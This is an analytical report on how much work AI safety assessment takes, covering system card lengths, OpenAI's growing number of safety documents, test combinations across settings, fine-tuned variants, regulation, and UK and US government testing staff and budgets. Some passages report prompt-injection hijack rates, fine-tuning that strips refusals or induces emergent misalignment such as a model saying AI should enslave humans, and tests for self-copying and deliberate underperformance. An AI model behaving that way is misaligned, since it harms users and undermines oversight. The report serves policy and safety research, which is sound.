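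The August 2026 edition is much longer, at 186 pages. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that almost all of it was new, so a page of a risk report may represent more new thinking than a page of a system card.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also shows which work the cards leave out. Its argument about misaligned models starts on page 17 and runs for more than 60 pages. It consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Someone has to gather evidence for each claim and check that it still holds for new models. The Fable 5.1 card updates this argument in about three pages.

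The risk report also describes how Anthropic reviews models before using them internally and how it monitors that use. It includes notes on unreleased models, and its table of contents lists a "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. Model 2 was apparently not yet public and so had no system card.

The Fable 5.1 card and the August risk report together have at least 396 pages, more than the 319 of the Fable 5 card. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic already had an earlier risk report when it released Fable 5, and because one report covers several models. But the risk reports appear to have grown from about 102 pages to 186 in half a year, which suggests that part of the assessment was expanding while the cards were getting shorter. Counting only the cards' pages would miss that expansion.

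### Shorter cards from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's and Google's cards are shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading the ones for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If length measured work, OpenAI and Google would be testing their models far less than Anthropic does.

A shorter system card doesn't necessarily mean that a company did less safety testing. A short public chapter can be based on a longer private report, as OpenAI's safeguards chapter on Astra is. Companies also differ in what they put in a card. Anthropic includes dozens of capability benchmarks and a chapter on model welfare, which together take up 90 pages of the Fable 5 card. Another company could leave out both without doing less safety testing. But a card might also be short because the company ran few tests, and an outsider can't easily tell which is the case.

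Page counts are a particularly poor way to compare companies. The number of pages in a PDF depends on its layout and charts, and a card published as a web page has no fixed number of pages. Word counts would be fairer if they covered the same subjects and included any separate reports. Even then, they would measure how much each company discloses, which may depend more on legal and competitive concerns than on how much testing it does.

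Researchers who study system cards tend to ask whether the reporting is good enough for readers to check the results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses transparency, verifiability and reporting practices, but not the models themselves. Length is a separate question, because a long card can still omit a detail that a reader needs to check a result, such as how many attempts the model had at a task.

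Long cards can also contain important mistakes. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card originally described the risk from misalignment as "low", while the relevant chapter described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after release. On the same day, it corrected the description of one benchmark, which had included a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the test. The mistakes are understandable in a document of 319 pages, but they show that checking a card also takes work, some of it after release.

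Developers also deliberately leave text out of public documents. Anthropic removed text from the published Opus 4.6 sabotage report that could help people misuse a model or reveal commercial secrets. For the pilot report, METR and an internal team that stress-tested the argument could read the removed text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether removing it was appropriate. The full version is therefore longer than the one the public can measure, and some of the review is done only on the full version.

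Outside testers don't fully control what appears in a card either. METR wrote the first draft of its summary for the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. That approval makes serious distortion less likely, but the length of the summary is still a poor measure of METR's effort. METR also noted that it hadn't checked whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

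### What length can support

Anthropic's published assessments cover many more subjects than they did in mid-2024, and it published at least twice as many pages of system cards in 2026 as in 2025. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how fast hours of work grew. Depending on how the same cards are compared, their length rose by 40% or nearly tripled in about a year, and the figures since June 2026 would suggest a decline. For OpenAI and Google, the evidence isn't enough to establish even a rough trend.

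Length does directly measure one part of the work, producing and reading the documents. Someone has to write a 200-page card, check the figures and get it approved before launch. People outside the company then have to read it, and even committed readers have begun to skip sections. The reviewer of the Fable 5 card passed over parts that had changed little since the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, Anthropic published three of the cards in the table and a risk report, at least 908 pages in all, not counting the Sonnet 5 card from the same period.

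Counting tests by type, and giving the most weight to those that people carry out, would measure the assessment itself better than the length of a system card does. If other developers disclosed the number of participants and the time limit for these human-run tests, as Anthropic sometimes does, researchers could compare the human work on two models directly, with little need to consider the length of their cards.

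## Counting products, updates and fine-tuned versions that need their own review

Developers often publish several safety documents for what is basically one model. The risk depends on the model, but also on the tools it can use, the instructions it runs under, who can access it and what safeguards are in place. When one of these changes, some earlier test results may no longer apply.

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model, by training GPT-5.5 further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't apply the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time. Instead, it relies mainly on limiting access to approved organisations. OpenAI reported ten biology and chemistry tests of the new version, four on useful research skills and six on abilities that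 could be dangerous. But it reused GPT-5.5's result on AI self-improvement and gave no new results for general abilities outside the life sciences.

This review was smaller than the one GPT-5.5 needed, but OpenAI staff also have to check each applicant's research purpose, governance and security, and may later have to investigate how the customer uses the model. The hours this takes grow with the number of customers, so counting system cards doesn't measure them.

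An update can need nearly as many tests as a new model, even if the name stays the same. In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, factual errors and dangerous abilities. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use. It ran the capability tests at the highest settings to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

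The update also left some work for after the launch. Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in its online experiments. OpenAI promised to investigate why the results differed.

### OpenAI's cards since 2024

In late November 2026, the latest eight entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page covered a cybersecurity model, a biology model, an image product, a voice model, a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, and three changes or additions to the GPT-6 family. Only one of the eight, an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra, covered a new general-purpose model.

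The table below sorts OpenAI's safety documents into four types:

- **New model:** a general-purpose text model with a new name or version number, including open-weight models.
- **Variant:** a version for a special purpose, such as coding or biology, or a quick-answer "Instant" version with its own card.
- **Update:** a changed version of something that keeps its name, or a second card for the same models.
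- **Product:** an agent, a safety tool, or a system for images, video or voice.

| Type | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | GPT-4o (Aug), o1-preview (Sept), o1 (Dec) | o3-mini (Jan), GPT-4.5 (Feb), o3 and o4-mini (Apr), gpt-oss (Aug), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (Mar), GPT-5.5 (Apr), GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-6 Astra (Sept), GPT-6.1 Terra |
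| Variant | none | GPT-5-Codex (Sept), gpt-oss-safeguard (Oct), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (Nov), GPT-5.2-Codex (Dec) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb), GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June), GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Update | none | o3 version of Operator (May), sensitive conversations (Oct) | GPT-5.6 general release (July), GPT-5.6 (Aug), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Oct), GPT-6 Luna (Oct) |
| Product | Sora (Dec) | Operator (Jan), deep research (Feb), 4o image generation (Mar), Codex (May), ChatGPT agent (July), Sora 2 (Sept) | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (Apr), GPT-Live (July), ChatGPT Images 2.5 (Sept), GPT-Live-1.1, ChatGPT Images 2.6, child-abuse image classifier |
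| Total | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Other documents per new-model document | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Many of the 2025 titles come from a copy of OpenAI's older safety page saved in August 2026 by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies. A few weeks later, OpenAI shortened the visible list from 14 documents to ten and put the rest behind a button, so counting only the visible entries would give too low a total.

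The table is probably incomplete for 2026 too. It lists no separate documents for GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. It also omits GPT-5.3 Instant and a June update to GPT-5.5 Instant, both of which OpenAI used as comparisons in later cards. Adding all four would lower the 2026 ratio from 3.0 to about 2.4.

Most of the jump from 2024 to 2025 came from new kinds of product. OpenAI launched agents that browse the web, do research and write code, and began training separate coding versions of its main models. Some of the increase may also reflect a greater willingness to publish.

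The further rise in 2026 has more to do with how OpenAI groups its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with safeguards adapted to each. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna appear in an appendix to the Astra card, and the table doesn't count that appendix separately. The number of new-model documents therefore fell from seven to five, even though OpenAI released more models.

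The rise disappears if we divide by the number of models instead of the number of documents. OpenAI released at least nine general-purpose models in 2025 and 13 in the first eleven months of 2026, by the count given earlier. There were 12 other documents in 2025 and 15 in 2026, or about 1.3 and 1.2 per model. Counting only OpenAI's models therefore leaves out more than half of the assessed items but probably gives about the right growth rate since 2025.

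The documents' titles don't reliably show whether they cover a new model or an update. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2, a new family of models, while the document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the Astra card. Sorting by title would undercount new models and overcount updates.

A staged launch can also add documents without adding models. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it limited access to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The card for general release followed on 9 July and the update on 6 August, so one family of models had three safety documents in six weeks. Much of the second card could presumably draw on the first, but someone still had to check that the conclusions held for a much larger group of users.

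The human work behind these documents varies widely. In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. The table counts this as one update, though more than 170 mental health experts helped with it, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that build on those for Images 2.0. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says those had the same foundations as the safeguards for Images 1.5. Each of these image reviews probably needed far less new work than the change for people in distress.

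Publication dates can also mislead about when the work was done. OpenAI deployed the change for people in distress on 3 October but didn't publish the addendum until 27 October, by which time most of the work must have been over.

Even so, OpenAI published at least twelve items between 3 September and late November 2026, or about one a week, if the two appendices to the Astra card count separately. Only three introduced new general-purpose models. On the day it added the appendix on Sol and Luna, OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores, because it had set up the original test wrongly, and published new results for Astra on revised alignment tests. Staff were therefore still working on Astra's results while they documented the next two models.

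### The same test in different settings

A single card can contain several versions of the same test. In its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2026) reports some results separately for its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and for claude.ai, its chat service. On claude.ai, the model follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from Anthropic.

Comparing a new model with an older one can give opposite results through the API and on claude.ai. In a test of political fairness, Anthropic measured how often its models acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41.4% of answers, slightly less often than the older Sonnet 5 at 45.7%. On claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to treat different viewpoints fairly, the rates were 60.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 52.9% for Sonnet 5.

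The differences in prompt injection are much larger. On one benchmark, Anthropic measured how often an attacker could hijack Claude Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The overall rate of 7.1% greatly overstates the risk for coding and understates it for computer use. A developer that tested only the coding agent would have badly underestimated the risk in the other two uses.

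OpenAI has found smaller differences of the same kind. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted attacks through email connections better than its predecessor, but did slightly worse on attacks through function calls, which let a model run outside software. OpenAI also tested whether the model asks the user to confirm risky actions when it operates a computer. Developers can change the rules for these confirmations, so OpenAI can't test every version in advance.

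New kinds of input and output bring new risks. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI had to check whether the model would identify people by their voices or imitate a voice without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two voice models that listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user to finish.

Different users can also need separate tests. OpenAI first published tests for users under 18 with the August 2026 update, because its rules for teenagers are stricter on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The Astra card has six categories of these tests.

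The number of possible tests grows quickly because each model can be tested in each setting for each risk. Suppose a developer has three models, each available in four settings (a chat app, a developer interface, a coding agent and a browser agent), and wants to check five risks. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations. Adding one model, one setting and one risk doubles the total to 4 × 5 × 6 = 120.

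In practice, the developer can leave out most of them. One plausible plan for the original 60 would be:

| Risk | Where the developer tests it | Tests for three models |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | One setting, at full reasoning effort | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | Coding agent | 3 |
| Harmful requests | Chat app and developer interface | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Coding agent and browser agent | 6 |
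| Misaligned behaviour | Coding agent and browser agent | 6 |
| Total | | 24 |

Some combinations make little sense to test, such as web page hijacking in a chat app that never reads web pages. For others, the result in one setting gives an upper limit for the rest. A model that fails a biology test with every tool and plenty of time to reason is unlikely to pass it in an ordinary chat. Developers may also test a small model less if a stronger one stayed below the danger threshold.

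Under this plan, a fifth setting in which the model operates a whole computer would add six tests, one for prompt injection and one for misaligned behaviour in each of the three models. Filling every cell would add 15 tests. But the plan depends on guesses about which results carry over, and the Haiku figures show that a guess based on the coding agent would have been wrong for computer use.

The combinations also differ in how much work they take. Testing a browser agent for the first time takes far more human work than running an existing browser test on another model, because someone has to build a realistic setting.

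### Fine-tuned versions

Customers can create further versions by fine-tuning a model themselves, as a bank might do with its customer service conversations. This can change the model's safety behaviour because fine-tuning adjusts the same internal numbers that earlier training set to make the model refuse harmful requests. If none of the new examples reinforce refusing, that tendency can weaken even when the customer means no harm.

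Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning the model on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made it comply with a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, but less.

Later experiments found an effect that is harder to check for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

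The fine-tuned model still refused most plainly harmful requests, so it could have passed a test that measured only refusals. In the version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported that some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. But the damage may be fairly easy to undo. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples restored a model's normal behaviour.

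Developers can't fully assess every customer's fine-tuned version, so they rely on automated checks. In 2025, OpenAI said it used software to screen the customer's training data for harmful content and, after training, to test the new version in 13 categories of harm. It blocked the version if it failed too many examples in any category.

Reviewing only the versions that fail automated tests takes much less staff time than reviewing every version. Suppose customers create 10,000 versions in a year, 1% of them fail, and each failure takes someone two hours to review. The reviews would take 200 hours in total, whereas spending one hour on every version would take 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time. But the automated process works only if it catches the dangerous versions, and the insecure-code experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. The training data in that experiment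 contained no violent or hateful text, and the worst answers came on subjects far from the training data.

With an open-weight model, the developer can't check other people's versions. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result. The work was demanding, but OpenAI had to do it only once, and the test gave a rough limit on what others could achieve with similar training.

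### When a changed model needs a new report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part.

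The law doesn't define "substantially modified", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 might qualify, because OpenAI changed both its knowledge and its refusal behavior. A small correction to a model's tone almost certainly wouldn't qualify. Many cases fall in between, such as the August versions of GPT-5.6.

Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model that the EU considers a systemic risk, a signatory has to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. It has to update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer or a serious incident could each give it such a reason. For its most capable models, a signatory also has to update the report at least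 every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code therefore covers some changes that leave the model itself untouched, such as giving it a browser, but these lead to an update of an existing report. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything a developer builds from the same large initial training run generally counts as one model. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would probably count as part of GPT-5.5, so the same work could produce two OpenAI cards but only one Model Report with an update. The full reports go to the AI Office, so most of this work won't show up in counts of public documents.

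Under the same guidelines, as a rule of thumb, another company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it doesn't know that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far too little computing power to reach this threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter (a model's internal numbers) for each token, or piece of text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 calculations, about 1/550,000 of the threshold. The experiments in which brief fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour would also fall far below it, so computing power is a poor measure of whether a modified model needs new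 tests. A more sensitive rule would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it could also require reports on thousands of harmless ones.

### Reviews that arguably should exist

A list of published system cards can't include reviews that nobody did or that the developer kept private. *Model System Cards* (2026), compiled by Ask Sage, which resells access to models, covers 18 OpenAI models as of July 2026. The three GPT-4.1 models have no formal card. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one.

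Five of the other models, including GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, share the card of a larger model or family. Ask Sage notes for some of the smaller ones that the shared card is the correct document, not a gap. That seems right if the card includes results for the smaller model or explains why the larger model's results apply to it.

Whether the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models need their own review is more contentious. In *the current sota model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They had noticed the issue after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored markedly higher than the cheaper version they had meant to test.

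Readers pointed out that a Pro version is probably the main model with more computing power for each question, so that it can make several attempts and choose the best. A correction to the post accepted this point, which supports OpenAI's view that the main model's results usually apply to Pro. If the main model is safe even when a malicious user builds elaborate software around it, OpenAI's own software shouldn't make it dangerous.

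But extra attempts can raise a model's scores, which matters when the model is already close to a danger threshold. OpenAI seems to agree, since it generally applied GPT-5's results to the Pro version but tested Pro's biological abilities separately because the main model was near the threshold. It again tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it thought the Pro setting could change the risk. The Rosalind card gives a good reason for separate testing, since GPT-5.5 Pro did better than the specialised biology model on virology, using roughly ten times as much computing power as GPT-5.5.

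Testing Pro only where it could change the conclusion is a sensible way to save work. But with GPT-5.4 Pro, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had decided that more testing wouldn't change the conclusion or had skipped the question. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had made a similar complaint about o3-pro. He argued that if the company thought a full assessment was a poor use of time, it should say so.

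The gap is much larger for agent products from other companies. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 highly autonomous and widely used agents, and only four had a safety document about the agent itself. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent.

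The researchers used only public information up to the end of 2025, so some of these companies may have done tests they didn't publish. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers do publish safety assessments. Those assessments cover part of the risk, such as what information about weapons the model can provide. They provide much less evidence about whether a particular agent will follow instructions hidden in an email, since that also depends on what the agent can read and do.

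Twenty-six of the 30 agents therefore had no card of their own. UK AISI's lightest assessments take one to two weeks each, so one team would need six months to a year to assess all 26 even at that level. By then, many of the agents would probably be running on a newer model.

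## Government testing before release and the staff who do it

Governments are more open than developers about what they spend on safety assessment, and they sometimes publish how many people do it. UK AISI also reports how many models it has tested, so outsiders can roughly estimate both its workload and its staff size. The budget and duties of its US counterpart, CAISI, are public, but the number of tests it has run is not.

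### What UK AISI has tested

In its first year, UK AISI concentrated on models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones. By October 2024, it had published results for four large language models and done "several" pre-deployment tests. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* describes two pre-deployment tests from that year, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1, both done jointly with the US institute. In December 2025, the institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models in total (Beaumont, 2025).

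UK AISI hasn't published a newer total, but public sources name at least nine models released in 2026 that it has tested:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models once
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra
- the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

Six of the nine are in the institute's own blog posts. For Fable 5, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had both Mythos and Fable before their release. For GPT-5.6, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's system card lists weaknesses the institute found.

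| Date | Models tested since November 2023 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4 with published results, plus "several" pre-deployment tests |
| December 2025 | more than 30 |
| November 2026 | at least 40 or so |

The last figure is probably too low. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It has also tested Google's Gemini, but no Gemini model from 2026 is among the nine.

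The totals also include tests that require very different amounts of work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released as early as 2022, before the institute existed. Staff periodically run automated tests on public models to get scores for comparison, which takes far less time than a pre-deployment test with outside experts.

The institute also covers a wider range of risks than it used to. In October 2024 it had four priorities: misuse for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on society; autonomous systems; and safeguards. The Trends Report treats loss of control as a separate area, with tests of whether a model can copy itself or deliberately underperform. By mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page also listed alignment, the control of models that may be misaligned, and AI's influence on people's views. A model tested in 2026 therefore probably goes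 through more kinds of test than one tested in 2024, although the institute doesn't use every method in every area.

Testing new models is only part of what the staff do. The institute published about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026, and only six are mainly about how particular new models performed or behaved in tests. The others cover software tools, research methods, grants, partnerships and an incident in the institute's own testing. Posts are a poor measure of staff hours, especially because so many test results stay private, but they suggest that not all of the staff should be counted as testers.

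### How many staff UK AISI has

The institute's staff and budget figures come from different dates and sources, so the record has gaps.

| Date | Technical staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14 researchers | £100 million in initial funding |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | no yearly figure found |
| Financial year 2025/26 | no dated figure found | £66 million |
| Mid-2026 | more than 100 | £60 million for 2026/27 |
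| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | no published plan found | £60 million a year, before an increase announced in October 2026 |

The 14 researchers worked for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Another 23 researchers joined between October 2023 and February 2024. The New York Times put the institute's staff at "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff and also has policy and operations teams, so the newspaper's figure probably refers to technical staff.

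If the institute tested only the four models with published results in its first year, it tested roughly 1.3 models for every ten of its 30 technical staff. It would then have tested at least 26 more in the 14 months to December 2025, or about 22 a year. With 100 technical staff, that is roughly 2.2 a year for every ten.

But the "several" pre-deployment tests could reverse the trend:

| Models actually tested in the first year | Models per ten technical staff, year to October 2024 | Yearly rate per ten technical staff, October 2024 to December 2025 |
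|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The two rates are equal if the institute tested about six models in its first year. The figure of 100 staff comes from mid-2026, and if the institute had only 80 in 2025, the rates would be equal at a little over seven models. The data therefore can't show whether the number of models per employee rose or fell, but they suggest that tripling the technical staff was roughly enough to keep up with the number of models. It may not have been enough to keep up with the work, since the staff were also testing for more risks. For 2026, the nine named models come to about one a year for every ten staff, but that is a minimum and can't be compared with the earlier rates.

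In October 2025, DSIT (2025), the government department then in charge of the institute, published plans to cut the institute's funding by 9% in 2026/27 and then hold it at £60 million a year until 2030. The department described this as enough "to maintain current operations". After inflation, the budget would have been shrinking while developers were releasing more models.

A year later the government changed course and pledged an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which doesn't specify over how many years. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million.

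More funding doesn't immediately give the institute more testers. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to work there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help private British firms become trusted testers, which would add capacity without the institute having to hire all the testers itself.

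The institute has also had a disruptive year. In July 2026 the new British government decided to break up DSIT. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as saying that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete replaced Beaumont, the interim director, in August. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). There is no public sign that the changes reduced the amount of testing.

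### CAISSI's growing list of duties

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. Developers give it their models voluntarily. Its predecessor signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies.

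Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements. Transformer reports that the department gave no reason. The removal makes the demand for tests harder to track, but it doesn't show that the agreements ended. In September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page still said that leading companies work with the centre on testing their most capable models before release.

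The centre has many duties besides testing for these companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, including measurement science, voluntary standards, security research, national security tests, and analysis of how US models compare with foreign ones. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page also lists checking foreign models for hidden backdoors and working to keep other countries from imposing "burdensome" rules on US technology.

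The think tank IFP grouped these tasks into four kinds of work and estimated what it would cost to do them all properly.

| Work | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and contact with industry | $10.2 million |
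| Support staff, computing, contracts and overheads (the remainder) | about $32 million |
| Total | up to $84 million |

Running tests and following developments account for only about a quarter of the cost of the four main kinds of work. Even that part involves a lot of reading. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

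The estimate may be too low because IFP assumes that the centre's tests, once built, can run for many years before needing major updates. Developers already have to update or replace some of their tests much sooner. If government tests become outdated as quickly, the centre can't move its engineers to other work after the first few years, though IFP expects it to.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second route for government testing, which runs through the national security agencies. It covers cyber abilities only. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the process, which works roughly like this:

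1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard that a model has to meet to count as highly capable.
3. The same director decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models", a term that the order doesn't publicly define.
4. The government asks participating developers for access to each covered model for up to 30 days.
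5. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Someone has to measure a model's cyber abilities before the NSA can decide whether the model is covered, so the government will probably test more models than it designates, unless officials rely on the developer's own results.

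The order makes workload harder to measure. The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't count the models above it, and the NSA doesn't publish how many people do this work. CAISSI's duty is to lead unclassified tests, so if more of the cyber work moves to classified settings, its budget and headcount will reflect less of total US capacity.

The federation objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the Defense Department and have secure facilities. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that adding another assessor takes time and resources. It presents the proposal mainly as a way to make the results more credible, but the proposal would also bring in technical staff whom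 neither the NSA nor CAISSI would have to recruit.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, presumably to carry out the order. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it had still not published the document. Later that month Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would check compliance with the pact. People outside the process still don't know which tests the framework requires or how many models it covers.

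### What the US spends and whom it employs

The reported gap between British and US funding varies from one article to the next. Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISSI. An Associated Press article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Neither shows its working, but at $1.34 to the pound the official figures reproduce both:

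| Report | UK AISI | CAISSI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | £66 million, or $88 million | $15 million | 5.9 |
| ABC News | £60 million, or $80 million | $10 million | 8.0 |

Both articles are right, but they use different assumptions. CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brings its 2026 total to about $15 million. The higher British figure is for 2025/26 and the lower one is for 2026/27. The New York Times compares £360 million in British funding with about $10 million in the US, but the British figure covers several years of funding and the US figure only one.

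CAISSI doesn't publish its headcount, but Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI has about 100 people, CAISSI has at most about 33.

The budget implies a similar number of staff. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other employment costs. Adding IFP's allowances for overheads, outside contracts and computing brings this to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33. Staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number, and a few highly paid researchers could lower it, but 20 to 35 is a reasonable guess.

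That is very few people for this work. The 34 models counted earlier for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2026 amount to about one per CAISSI employee, counting all roles. CAISSI surely doesn't test all of them, but it also has agreements with Microsoft and xAI, and it assesses Chinese models, for which it needs no agreement if anyone can download them.

CAISSI has six technical and partnership teams, and on 30 September 2026 its careers page listed all six as not hiring. Between mid-2025 and 2026 the yearly appropriation stayed at $10 million while the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five, so funding per company fell from $5 million to $2 million.

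CAISSI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office.

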